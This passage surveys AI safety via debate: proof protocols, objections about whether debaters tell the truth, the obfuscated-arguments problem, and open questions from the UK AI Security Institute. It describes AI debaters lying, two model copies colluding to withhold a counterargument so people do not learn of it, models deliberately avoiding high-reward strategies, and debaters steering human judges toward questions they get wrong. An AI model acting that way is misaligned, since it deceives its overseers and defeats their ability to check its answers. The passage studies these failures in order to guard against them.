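Arithmetization and sumcheck fail on steps that query the judge, but they still work on the rest of the program. A could list all 1,024 questions and verdicts and prove the rest with GKR, as a single prover can. B would only have to point out a wrong verdict. Unlike in bisection, A could not cheat on the ordinary steps even if B were dishonest or careless.

The algebraic protocols for competing provers do not generally carry over to a black-box judge. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian used low-degree polynomials to decide PSPACE problems in fewer rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these techniques do not relativize, so a debate before a human judge needs more rounds.

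Spot-checking works with a black-box judge only if the program is robust. For the contract program, a sample of 200 verdicts would miss a single wrong verdict about 80 percent of the time. The judge doesn't need a sample when the opponent is reliable, because the opponent points out the error. Sampling is a useful safeguard when the opponent might be unreliable. A robust program can also tolerate honest prediction errors that would make an honest prover lose a bisection.

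Nobody appears to have used unambiguous proofs or batching in debate. Debate has little need for batching, because B can pick the false claim, so a million claims take one dispute. The 2016 protocol for programs with small memory would not work here, because it relies on the theory of probabilistically checkable proofs, which fails for black-box computations. The checksums used in batching do carry over, since they are sums of data, and the single-prover protocols for robust programs already use them with an oracle. Arbitrum's BoLD comes close to unambiguity, since it leaves only one correct move at each point.

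### What debate assumes about the debaters

Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate requires two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. The truthfulness requirement worries them most, because it depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That claim may be false in a particular setting.

The theorems allow the debaters to have unequal abilities. In doubly efficient debate, an honest debater can win against a far stronger liar. The honest debater must still be able to run the whole computation and predict the judge, which may be demanding.

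Irving and colleagues reply that nobody has to lie in a debate, since both systems choose their own answers and may defend the same one. They hope that training will produce truthfulness, if honest arguments win more often. They tested this on handwritten digits, with a judge like the six-pixel classifier in Guan and colleagues' test, which is right 59.4 percent of the time. An honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The honest player won 88.9 percent of the time, or 74.4 percent if the liar did not have to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance. The experiment supports the claim that honest arguments win more often in one simple game between equally strong players, but it does not show that lies are hard to defend before a human judge.

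*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumption of a truthful debater with conditions on training. Training must come close to an equilibrium in which neither debater can gain by changing its strategy, and honesty must be the best strategy at that equilibrium. The human judges must also be reliable enough on the questions they receive. The developer also needs evidence that the models are not deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn high rewards. For example, two copies of a model might both withhold a good counterargument because they don't want people to know about it. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get such evidence, and they do not think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible today.

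The objection still applies to today's systems. No theorem about debate covers the case where both debaters are dishonest, and the replies to the objection only replace an assumption about the debaters with several assumptions about their training.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

An honest debater can also lose because it cannot find its opponent's mistake. Suppose x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and A claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows x is not prime without revealing a factor. A divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no divisor of x. One of these claims is false, but B would have to factor x to know which. If B guesses a range each time and A divides it into ten again, B's chance of reaching the divisor after about 300 rounds is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

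*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem after it came up in test debates about physics. The judge cannot solve it by believing a debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, since a liar can say the same about any long and correct argument.

Doubly efficient debate avoids the problem because A must write out its whole argument, and 10³⁰⁰ divisions are too many to write out. In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, B only assigns probabilities to A's subclaims, and A earns a reward by showing that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. A therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither A nor B can locate.

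### Questions from the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a research program of the UK AI Security Institute that also supported Chen, Kalai and Xi's work, has published a list of open problems. Several of those in the UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* concern the prover-estimator protocol:

- The protocol gives up counterarguments, which were central to the original form of debate. Can a new version bring them back, and perhaps add cross-examination, without letting obfuscated arguments win? The list asks specifically whether techniques from proofs with several provers could help.
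- B needs more computing power than A. The bound on B's size contains the factor 2^(3q) when A makes q subclaims at a time, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Can anyone remove such factors or prove that they are necessary? The known way of constructing B also takes exponential time.
- A correct argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Is there a general way to make unstable arguments stable, as error-correcting codes do for unreliable hardware? The right definition of stability is also on the list. In July 2026, a revision of the paper changed the definition to correct an error in the main theorem.
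- A has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue. How much accuracy does it really need?
- Can a protocol prevent debaters from holding back their best answers to keep training from reinforcing them?

Debate protocols usually treat the judge as an oracle whose answers are correct, but people make systematic mistakes, and a debater can steer the dispute towards a question that most people get wrong. The UK AI Security Institute asks whether B could be given a way to block such questions before they reach the judge.
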